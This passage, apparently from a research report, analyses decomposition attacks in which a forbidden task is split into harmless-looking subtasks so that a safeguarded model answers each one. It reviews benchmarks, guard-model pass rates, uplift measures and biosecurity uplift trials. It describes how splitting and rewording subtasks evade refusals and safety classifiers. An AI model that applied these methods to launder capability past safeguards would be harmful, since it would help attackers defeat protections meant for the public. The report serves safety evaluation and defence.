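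Some subquestions failed because they left out the context needed to answer them. For one cybersecurity question about a program's output, the helper wrote a subquestion about the values of the program's variables but didn't include the program, and the protected model replied that there was no code. The helper often left out context in this way, even though its instructions and examples warned against it. Other questions were about single facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the opening date of a bridge, and the helper just repeated the original question as its subquestion.

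### What the splitter costs

None of these experiments tested two of the methods on the same tasks, so we can't rank the methods by success rate, but we can more directly compare how much work they require.

| | Manual | One-shot | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | A division for each kind of task | Instructions | Instructions and worked examples of splitting |
| What the splitter must know | Which part is hard but innocent | Which harmless tasks share the difficulty | What is still missing, and how to ask for it without the context |
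| Requests to the protected model per attempt | 1 | 3 | Up to 6 |

With so few requests, fees hardly matter, and once the instructions exist, a new task takes almost no human time. The main requirement is a competent splitter. In manual splitting, this is a person, who has to start again whenever the kind of task changes. In the automated methods, it is the helper, and a weak helper may waste requests on unanswerable questions. Adaptive splitting gives the helper a chance to replace them with better ones, but a filter might flag any extra request.

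A small model can probably learn to split tasks more easily than it can learn to solve them. In *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024), a large model taught a small one using harmless reasoning problems. The small model was a good substitute for the large one at dividing problems, but performance fell significantly when it also had to solve them. The suggested explanation is that dividing a problem depends more on logic than on knowledge, so a few demonstrations may be enough. Brown and colleagues also improved a helper by training it on 700 harmless example splits. The helper's ability still limits what an attacker gains. Russinovich and colleagues found this in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Microsoft's study of capability laundering, where helpers worked over many rounds.

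### Agents and ready-made splits

In most of the experiments so far, a model produces text. In DecompBench, a set of test tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues presented in June 2026, agents act inside a simulated company with databases, file storage and code repositories. The 253 tasks cover eight categories of harm, the largest being audit tampering and financial crime. An agent completes a task only if the company's systems end up in the harmful state the task describes.

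The researchers built the tasks to be split. They started with 101 hand-written outlines, each a diagram of abstract steps with arrows showing which steps need the output of others, and matched the steps to operations the agents could perform. GPT-4o turned each plan into a harmful task and later divided the task into subtasks. It had a description of the company's systems and detailed instructions for making each subtask look like routine work. This is one-shot splitting, but the splitter was more capable than the small helpers in the earlier experiments, and people did much more of the preparation.

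The result was 1,522 subtasks, between three and nine per task and six on average. Three guard models, which are programs trained to recognise unsafe text, classified between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks as harmless. One human annotator labelled a random sample of 150 and agreed with the guard models 95% to 99% of the time. If the remaining 3% were spread at random, about one task in six would contain a subtask that a guard model classified as unsafe.

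Kothamasu and colleagues gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then as separate subtasks. They cleared the conversation after every subtask, so only changes to files and systems carried over. Three quarters of the outcome checks used fixed rules, and the rest relied partly on a language model. The table shows the results from the October 2026 revision, as percentages of tasks.

| Agent | Refused whole | Refused any subtask | Completed whole | Completed when split |
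|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 6 | 0 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 | 6 | 3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 17 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 15 | 0 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of them after the tasks were split. Once a good split exists, carrying it out is quick. A full run of the split tasks took about 36 hours per agent, or eight and a half minutes per task.

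GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the most capable of these agents, yet they completed fewer split tasks than the small models from the same companies. This conflicts with the scaling result of Jones and colleagues. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' work and attribute this to overthinking. Refusals must also have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's and its refusal rate was 11 points higher, so the additional refusals could account for about half of the gap. For Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, they could account for about a third. The larger models ran only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but newer safeguards may be catching some of the pieces.

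Between 68% and 97% of the split tasks that an agent failed to complete involved no refusal, only mistakes such as a malformed command or a misread value. More than half of GPT-5-mini's mistakes first appeared in the last third of the sequence. In one case, the agent misread a reply, and every later step used the wrong value. The subtasks were fixed in advance, so nobody could notice an error and repeat the step, as an adaptive attacker could. These completion rates therefore probably understate what a persistent attacker would achieve with the same agents.

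The benchmark provides less evidence about uplift. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and it completed none, but they did not give it the subtasks. A somewhat stronger model without refusals might complete many of the subtasks by itself, in which case the attacker would not need a protected model.

### Splittable by design

Every task in DecompBench began as a diagram of separable steps, so the researchers knew how to split it before they wrote it. The 68% for GPT-5-mini therefore doesn't estimate how many harmful tasks can be split. Jones and colleagues also chose kinds of task that suited their methods. Glukhov and colleagues used a fairer sample in this respect, because they selected questions for being flagged rather than for being divisible. On those questions, splitting sometimes failed for lack of a good subquestion.

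As a partial comparison, Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on whole and split versions of MT-AgentRisk, an earlier set of 365 agent tasks that was not designed around splitting. Splitting raised the completion rate from 33% to 49% for GPT-5-mini, from 32% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 30% to 51% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The gains for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about a quarter or less of their gains on DecompBench.

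Part of the difference arises because the agents refused fewer of the MT-AgentRisk tasks to begin with, so splitting had fewer refusals to remove. The share of refusals removed is more informative. On DecompBench, splitting removed 92% to 94% of refusals for these three agents. On MT-AgentRisk, whose tasks were not designed to be split, it removed 47% for GPT-5-mini and about 64% for the other two. Designing tasks to be split therefore seems to make a large difference, although each MT-AgentRisk figure comes from a single run and the two sets also differ in how harmful their tasks are.

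A benchmark like DecompBench is most useful for comparing services. Every agent gets the same subtasks, so differences in the results reflect the agents and their safeguards, not the skill of whoever split the task. For the same reason, the results don't include the work of finding a split. The researchers did that work in advance when they prepared their outlines, catalogue of operations and description of the company's systems. An attacker targeting an unfamiliar organisation would have to gather much of this information first. To estimate how easily forbidden tasks in general can be split, researchers would need to sample requests that services refuse, give a splitter a fixed budget for each, and count it as a failure when the splitter finds no usable split.

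## How much the recombined answers add

An attacker who completes a split task may have gained nothing from the protected model. Suppose a pupil asks the homework helper about the fence exercise in pieces and then hands in the correct area. The tool is responsible for that success only if it could have solved the exercise, refuses it when asked outright, and the pupil would have failed without it. If the tool couldn't solve the exercise, its refusal made no difference, and if it doesn't refuse, the pupil could have pasted in the whole exercise.

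Few experiments measure all three baselines. For DecompBench, for example, Kothamasu and colleagues did not measure how well the agents could do a whole task if they were willing, so the completion rates can't be read as uplift.

Researchers have published two measures of uplift for reductions. One is the difference Δ(T) = r_attack − r_weak, the attack's success rate minus the helper's own. The other comes from *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, where Salem and four Microsoft colleagues first collect the tasks that meet all three conditions, which they call candidates, and then compute

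U = (candidates the helper solves with the protected model's answers) / (all candidates).

Suppose a helper solves 60 of 100 tasks alone, and the protected model could solve 20 of the other 40 but refuses them. If the helper solves 10 of those 20 with assistance, U is 50%, while Δ over the whole set is 10 percentage points. Over just the 20 candidates, the two measures agree, because candidates are by definition tasks the helper can't solve alone.

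### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues built their test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP test questions to be harder and more harmful. They generated 4,800 candidates to get the 50 biology questions. The helper was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and every attack could make twelve requests to the protected model per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column shows results with more subtasks and a helper trained to split questions better.

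| Protected model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

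The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5 overstates how much an attacker gains. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a person who guesses gets about 25%. GPT-5 scored below that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the 1.3% mainly measures how reliably it refused.

The helper working alone is a better baseline. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, answered its own subtasks and combined the answers, it scored 27.6% to 33.2%, depending on the number of subtasks. GPT-5 added 17 to 23 percentage points to that, or roughly nine to twelve questions out of fifty.

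We can also correct for guessing. If the attacker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + 0.25(1 − k). A score of 50.6% corresponds to knowing 34% of the answers, and the scores the helper got alone correspond to 3% to 11%. GPT-5's answers made a real difference, but the attacker still had to guess on about two thirds of the questions.

Guessing also affects the comparison with jailbreaks. A reduction benefits from guessing automatically, since the helper always picks an option. All four jailbreaks left GPT-5 below the 25% expected from guessing alone, but an attacker could combine the two by guessing whenever the jailbreak failed. If every miss was a refusal, the best jailbreak plus guessing would score about 39% (18.7 plus a quarter of the remaining 81.3). Splitting would still be ahead, by 12 points instead of 32.

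The improved splitting beat the best jailbreak on only three of the seven protected models: GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5. The jailbreaks are older methods, and the models have since been superseded. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models and found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models become more capable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the loss was negligible on four of five benchmarks, although accuracy still fell on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. An attacker who gets a jailbreak to work on a recent model may therefore get nearly all of its ability, whereas a reduction passes everything through a weaker helper.

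The answer key is another weak point, because no experts checked it. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct when DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 agreed on it. Still, the questions do seem to measure knowledge of biology, since scores on them correlated strongly with scores on hard biology tests across ten models (a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions). A second set of only 15 cybersecurity questions showed smaller gains, partly because the protected models refused fewer of them in the first place.

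### What more subtasks and a better splitter add

With Mixtral 8x22B as the helper and GPT-4.1 as the protected model, accuracy on the refused questions rose as the helper asked more subquestions. The extra computation alone might explain this gain, so Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment on the WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers when asked. Splitting those questions into subquestions did worse than asking GPT-4.1 directly.

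Splitting a task hurts performance even when the protected model answers every subquestion, because that model never sees the whole problem and the weaker helper has to draw the conclusion. An attacker therefore gains from splitting only when refusals would have hurt performance more. This is probably why splitting added so little on o3-mini, which already answered 77.7% of the questions directly.

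Training the helper to split tasks better recovers some of the loss. The 700 example splits used for training came from ordinary exam questions, so o3-mini had no reason to refuse to write them. Training took 40 minutes on eight high-end processors. This training and the larger number of subtasks together raised the success rate from 52.0% to 68.8% on o3 and from 45.3% to 50.6% on GPT-5, but made no difference on o3-mini.

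The helper had learned to ask better questions but still depended on another model for the answers. To test whether training had simply made it better at biology, the researchers had the trained model split the questions and the original Qwen2.5-7B do the rest, without the protected model. Accuracy was between 29.6% and 32.4%, about the same as before.

The protected model still refused some subquestions. In a further test on 126 easier questions, jailbreaking the protected model on the subquestions it refused raised the success rate only from 84% to 87%. The model in that test was small and open, so the attack could use its internal workings, which a commercial service keeps private.

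### A stronger helper leaves less to add

The difficulty filter removed questions that Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B could answer. Brown and colleagues tried some larger open models as helpers, with six subquestions and no special training.

| Helper | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

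Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions by itself, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.6% with GPT-5's help and the improved splitting. An attacker with enough computing power to run the 72B model would do better to download it and ask it directly than to run a reduction with the 7B model. When Qwen3-235B was the helper, using GPT-5 did not improve on Qwen3-235B's score alone. That solo score may be inflated, because a Qwen3 model also helped set the answer key.

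Llama 3.1 405B seems to gain the most, but part of its 37-point uplift comes from its low score alone, which was partly due to refusing questions. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals with modest additional training, so r_weak would be more informative if researchers removed them first.

The gains also depend on which model answers the subquestions. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points to Qwen3-235B's score, while GPT-5 added none. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* isolates this factor by changing only the protected model. For each of 600 harmful aims, the same 14-billion-parameter helper wrote five subquestions and combined the protected model's replies. Four model judges then compared pairs of results and chose the one that would help an attacker more.

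Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, results built on the larger models' answers tended to win the pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2 was competitive even though it partly refused 19% of the subquestions, because a partial refusal can still contain something useful. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11% outright and did comparatively badly. But the comparisons don't include the helper working alone, so they rank the protected models against each other without showing how much any of them adds.

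The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect better models to be more useful here. Let R be the probability that the combined answers amount to the forbidden result, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that reproduces the distribution of answers in its training data. With k subquestions,

|R − R*| ≤ √((δ₁ + … + δₖ) / 2),

where δᵢ measures how far the real model's answers to subquestion i diverge from the ideal model's. As models improve, the δs shrink and R must approach R*. If the training data contain the makings of a forbidden result, R* may be high.

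In practice the bound may be very weak. Each δ covers a whole answer, so small divergences add up over its length. If a model diverges by 0.01 per token (a word or part of one), δ is 2 for a 200-token answer. For five such answers the right-hand side is about 2.2. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound would allow any value of R.

### The capability gap in cybersecurity

In the Microsoft study, the helpers worked in a software environment instead of answering questions. They ran commands and consulted the protected model when they got stuck, each time in a fresh conversation. The tasks came from two benchmarks, each with 43 usable tasks. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, where the solver has to find a hidden string. BountyBench uses known flaws in real software, and a demonstration of a flaw counts only if it works before the official fix and fails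 after it.

Such a helper needs supporting software, called a harness, to keep notes, trim long outputs and recover from malformed commands. A good harness can turn failures into successes on its own. Salem and colleagues therefore gave the helper the same harness in both conditions and changed only whether it could consult. They allowed three attempts per task.

The table shows how many candidates each helper solved with assistance. All four helpers were open models with their refusals removed.

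| Helper | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The candidate sets are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 33% to 79% for 8 of 14 and about 45% to 94% for 7 of 9. Opus could solve fewer of the tasks itself, which left fewer and different candidates, so the higher percentages with Opus don't show that it was the better adviser. Among the candidates the two protected models shared, Muse solved the same six with either one.

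Luck may also inflate U. A task became a candidate when the helper failed it three times. If the helper solves a task in one attempt out of ten, it has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, and then a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three more attempts, even if the protected model contributes nothing. The researchers ran only the assisted condition after choosing the candidates, so the results don't show how many the helper would have solved in a second unassisted run. Luck could explain a result of 2 out of 21 but is unlikely to explain 8 out of 14.

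Comparing the two Gemma models task by task is more revealing. With GPT-5.5, all 14 of the 31B model's CyBench candidates were also candidates for the 12B model. The 31B model solved eight of them and the 12B model solved none. The two tasks that the 12B model solved with GPT-5.5 were ones the 31B model had solved without help, as were the four it solved with Opus and all those it solved on BountyBench. At best, the protected model gave the 12B model some of what the attacker could have had by running the 31B model.

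Factors other than size also mattered. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but with help from GPT-5.5, Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more. The ability to use advice well seems to be partly separate from the ability to solve tasks alone.

The traces from one BountyBench task show what this skill involves. Gemma 4 31B consulted three times in 11 rounds, tested each reply locally, and succeeded. Muse failed in all six of its attempts. In the three with Opus, it consulted 18, 21 and 27 times, and 19 of the 66 completed replies were refusals. It repeatedly asked Opus to read files that existed only in Muse's own environment, and kept asking about facts it had already received. Muse made far more requests than Gemma and still failed, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the effort required unless we know how competent the helper is.

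Seven CyBench candidates went unsolved by every combination that tried them, whichever helper it used. Only Muse solved any of the three candidates labelled hard, and it solved one, although 19 of the 43 tasks had no difficulty label.

The effect is modest when measured over the whole benchmark. If Gemma 4 31B keeps its 14 BountyBench successes, solving three more tasks with GPT-5.5 raises its success rate from 33% to 40%. On CyBench, eight more tasks add 19 percentage points. U excludes tasks that the helper could do alone and tasks that the protected model couldn't do, so it is appropriate for measuring what a refusal protects, but not the chance that an attacker succeeds.

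### Refusals made for the experiment

Salem and colleagues tested what GPT-5.5 and Opus could do by giving them the whole tasks with the companies' own safeguards still on. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the CyBench tasks and Opus solved 25. Every candidate task was therefore one that the commercial service had already completed when asked directly, so a real attacker would not have needed to split it.

The refusals came from an extra prompt that told the protected model to decline offensive security work. The researchers put the same prompt before and after each subtask, so the reductions had to get past it too. This makes the test stricter than ordinary use in one respect, since a real attacker's subtasks would not include that prompt. But a refusal produced by a prompt may differ from one produced by training or a separate filter. The experiment shows that users can draw on a model's ability through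 subtasks even when a policy forbids the whole task. It does not measure how much of that ability they could get past the safeguards on tasks that companies actually refuse, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation of their added prompt.

The tasks in the biology part of the study covered eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. Each condition had 200 responses, and a model judge scored each response out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when asked directly, because the provider's real safeguards blocked the requests.

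| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B alone | 62.3 |
| With the harness, no consultation | 75.3 |
| With the harness and GPT-5.5 | 83.1 |
| With the harness and Grok-4.3 | 83.1 |

The total gain was 20.8 points, of which 13.0 came without the protected model, GPT-5.5, and 7.8 came from consulting it. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made GPT-5.5's contribution look nearly three times as large as it was. The harness also gave the helper some of the scoring rubric, which a real attacker would not have, so part of the 13.0 may come from writing to the rubric. The 7.8 points were spread unevenly across steps, with one step gaining essentially nothing from consultation and another gaining about 15 points with Grok.

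The first baseline was missing here because the safeguards prevented the researchers from finding out what GPT-5.5 would have scored if it had complied. They therefore could not compute what share of the gap was closed. The consultations closed about 32% of the gap that remained after the harness if the model's true ability was worth 100 points, and about 80% if it was worth 85.

### Can a model judge recognise a working answer?

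CyBench and BountyBench have automatic checks, but the biology responses were judged by Grok-4.3, one of the two models that helped write them. It gave the responses assisted by GPT-5.5 the same average score as those it had assisted itself, so it did not obviously favour its own contributions. A bigger concern is that a higher score may not mean a plan is more likely to work.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested two ways of grading chemistry procedures by planting realistic mistakes in good answers and checking whether the scores fell. A rubric that counted technical keywords caught 10.5% of the mistakes. A model that compared each answer with reference answers, one part at a time, caught 50.9%. In a separate comparison of 120 pairs of answers, the model agreed with human experts 88% of the time and the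 keyword rubric 75%. Choosing the longer answer every time matched the experts' choice in 72% of pairs.

An expert wrote the Microsoft rubrics around practical usefulness, so the 10.5% figure doesn't directly apply to them. But Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, reports similar trouble with biology answers. He set pass marks in advance for judges from three model families, on tests such as whether a score moved in the right direction after an edit and stayed the same after a change of format. None of the judges passed when scoring several criteria at once.

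These errors matter more in a procedure, which may produce nothing if one step is wrong, than in an essay, which is still mostly right if one fact is wrong. A rise from 75.3 to 83.1 could therefore reflect a correction that makes a plan work, or only better explanations in a plan that still contains the mistake. According to the Microsoft study, its scores measure the quality of responses, not operational success.

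### Permitted answers as training data

An attacker can also use permitted answers to train the helper, so that it no longer needs to consult anyone when it attempts the forbidden task. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured this with the share of the gap recovered,

(score after training − score before) / (protected model's score − score before),

where the protected model's score comes from a jailbroken version. This is similar to U, but it works for scores on a scale as well as for tasks that succeed or fail.

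On eight chemical-weapons tasks, training on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These figures use the judge that compares answers part by part. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers recovered little or made the model worse, so most of the gain came from the protected model's answers. With harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, training recovered 71.1% of the original gap for Llama 3.3 70B.

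In another comparison, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmful answers that safeguards are supposed to block. This recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for training on permitted answers. Refusing the harmful requests therefore removed about a third of what the attacker could have gained from training. The refusals did not affect how the trained model behaves afterwards, because the attacker runs it privately.

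## Which forbidden tasks resist cheap reduction

Forbidden tasks differ a great deal in how easily they split. When researchers tested attacks through fresh accounts, one plan sufficed to reduce 262 of 491 refused tasks, while the other 229 took more than one plan or resisted altogether. Five properties might make a task expensive to reduce:

- The output is itself the harm, so an attacker has no harmless version to ask for.
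- Nobody else needs the hard step, so a provider can refuse it at little cost to other users.
- Each step depends on earlier results, or on surroundings that keep changing.
- The helper, whether a model or a person, can't tell what is missing or fit the answers together.
- Carrying out the plan takes materials, hands-on skill or scale that text does not supply.

### Harm in the output itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for the newsletter AI Snake Oil, that a model usually can't distinguish misuse from ordinary use because it doesn't see the context. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse to write phishing emails,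 the model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. In this report's terms, phishing reduces to one permitted step, writing the email, and the attacker needs very little skill to do the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. They name sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and they think it important that models refuse to produce the images. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that the choice has to be made case by case.

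A filter can recognise intrinsically harmful content without knowing anything about the user, but only if the finished content passes through it. An attacker with a weak private tool can ask the service for something permitted and use that tool to make the last change, as Jones and colleagues did to produce explicit images of adults. Copyrighted text is even easier to obtain through permitted requests. If a service will quote any short passage of a book, an attacker can request them all and join them up without any skill.

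The property makes a reduction hard to carry out only when the last change is difficult. If the private tool would have to produce nearly all of the harmful content itself, refusals work well, but they withhold little because the protected model has little to contribute.

The essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A provider can block these images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Many do, because their users lose far less than they would if the model refused to write any email.

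### A hard step that nobody else needs

A matched benign request is an ordinary user's request for the same help that an attacker needs. A provider loses more by refusing a step that has many of these requests. For example, thousands of honest pupils ask where a curve peaks, so a homework tool that refused the question would be a poor tool. If the exercise instead relied on a rule that the teacher had made up for the test, only pupils with that test would ask about it, and the tool could refuse them all without harming anyone else.

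In cybersecurity, organisations hire penetration testers to break into their own systems. These testers do many of the same subtasks as intruders, such as listing what a network contains or checking whether a known flaw affects a program. A provider that refused to help with these subtasks would also turn away the people who fix the flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor think harmful and legitimate questions in biology overlap almost completely. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one. But blocking most harmful requests is easier than this suggests. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused most of the requests it should have refused and still allowed nearly all the benign ones.

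Older safeguards were looser. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several leading models from 2025, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting information with both beneficial and harmful uses. An attacker may also find help in a neighbouring field. In a case study from GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a person without biology expertise used a general coding agent to do specialist work on a biological AI model in one weekend, and the agent never refused.

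Palisade Research's *Decomposition*, a summary of work on splitting harmful tasks, goes further and calls the subtasks indistinguishable from regular ones. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Expected Harm*. They had a helper split harmful prompts from public benchmarks, then ran the subtasks through two guard models. The table shows what passed, both with simple splitting and with instructions to keep every subtask mild and easy to carry out.

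| | Subtasks passed | Tasks with every subtask passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, simple splitting | 76% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3, simple splitting | 82% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard, with instructions | 91% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3, with instructions | 96% | 84% |

Simple splitting produced about 7.5 subtasks per task. If the guards had flagged subtasks at random, about 13% of tasks would have passed Qwen3Guard with no subtasks flagged, and 23% would have passed Llama Guard. The actual shares were 36% and 45%, so the flags clustered in certain tasks, as we would expect if some tasks contain a step that is hard to disguise. But the extra instructions removed more than half of the blocks, so many of the flagged steps must have been badly worded rather than inherently recognisable. We also can't say whether the guards could block the remaining steps without blocking many ordinary requests, because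 the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary requests they would block.

### Steps that depend on one another

The two questions about the fence exercise can be sent in either order or at the same time. Many tasks don't allow this. Suppose a chess club forbids its members to consult a model during a game. A player who wants to cheat can't prepare the questions in advance, because they depend on the opponent's moves. Each request has to include the current position, so a 40-move game may take 40 requests, and anyone who read them in order could tell they came from a single game. This dependence makes the reduction longer and easier to notice, though each request is still an ordinary question about chess.

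Dependence between steps also lets errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole sequence works only 36% of the time. If the attacker can recognise a failed step and repeat it once, the sequence works 95% of the time. Success therefore depends on how quickly and clearly the attacker can tell that a step has failed. A program that crashes gives an error message within seconds, while a failed cell culture may take days to detect.

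Models often struggle with long sequences of steps, as GPT-5-mini's late mistakes in DecompBench showed. The UK government's AI Security Institute described a similar weakness in biology in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but had trouble producing a complete design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

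The same report shows this weakness shrinking. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. These models had no protected model to consult, but a helper that can keep track of a long task is also better able to split one.

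### A helper that cannot fit the answers together

The weak helper can also be a person. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model's knowledge such a person can use. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models beat the experts.

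Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. These novices could paste in the whole question, so they didn't have to split it. They lost accuracy by asking badly or by failing to recognise the best answer, and a real reduction would add losses from splitting. The sample is small for such a broad result. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 others typically did one coding task each.

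A better-trained person should lose less by reducing a forbidden task to permitted ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. They could also do more without a model, which would reduce the uplift. Laboratory evidence on this is thin. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the researchers behind the novice trial described below wants work on similar trials of expert teams to begin now. The researcher expects those trials to be substantially harder to run.

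### Carrying out the plan

Whether carrying out a plan counts toward the effort of reduction depends on what is forbidden. If the forbidden task is to write instructions, the reduction ends when the instructions are complete. If it is to make something physical, the attacker still has to get materials and do the work, whether or not the service refuses anything.

The largest public test of it is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but made only a harmless virus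 used to carry genes. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In cell culture, keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was clearer among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The group with AI also finished this task about six days earlier.

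So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more plausible than none. Any benefit was still smaller than surveyed experts and forecasters had expected. They had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

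Many of the novices seem to have lacked a workable plan, not just the manual skill to carry one out. In a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' chats and notebooks for the cloning task, in which they had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials, 56 were recorded in the trial as requesting the right ones, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

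The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% among the 29 people with a workable plan. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have finished instead of 12 if all had started with such a plan. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Even so, much of the failure came from bad advice that the novices did not recognise as bad, which is the helper's problem again. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and depend less on well-written prompts. Better advice would not have been enough for everyone, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

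Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, distinguish routine skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a protocol properly in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture in eight weeks, but very few managed the whole sequence.

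The British evidence is more worrying, but harder to assess. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet. That result is about written plans, although the institute confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute also concluded from internal studies that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without the success rates and the results of a comparison group, this conclusion is difficult to compare with the Active Site trial.

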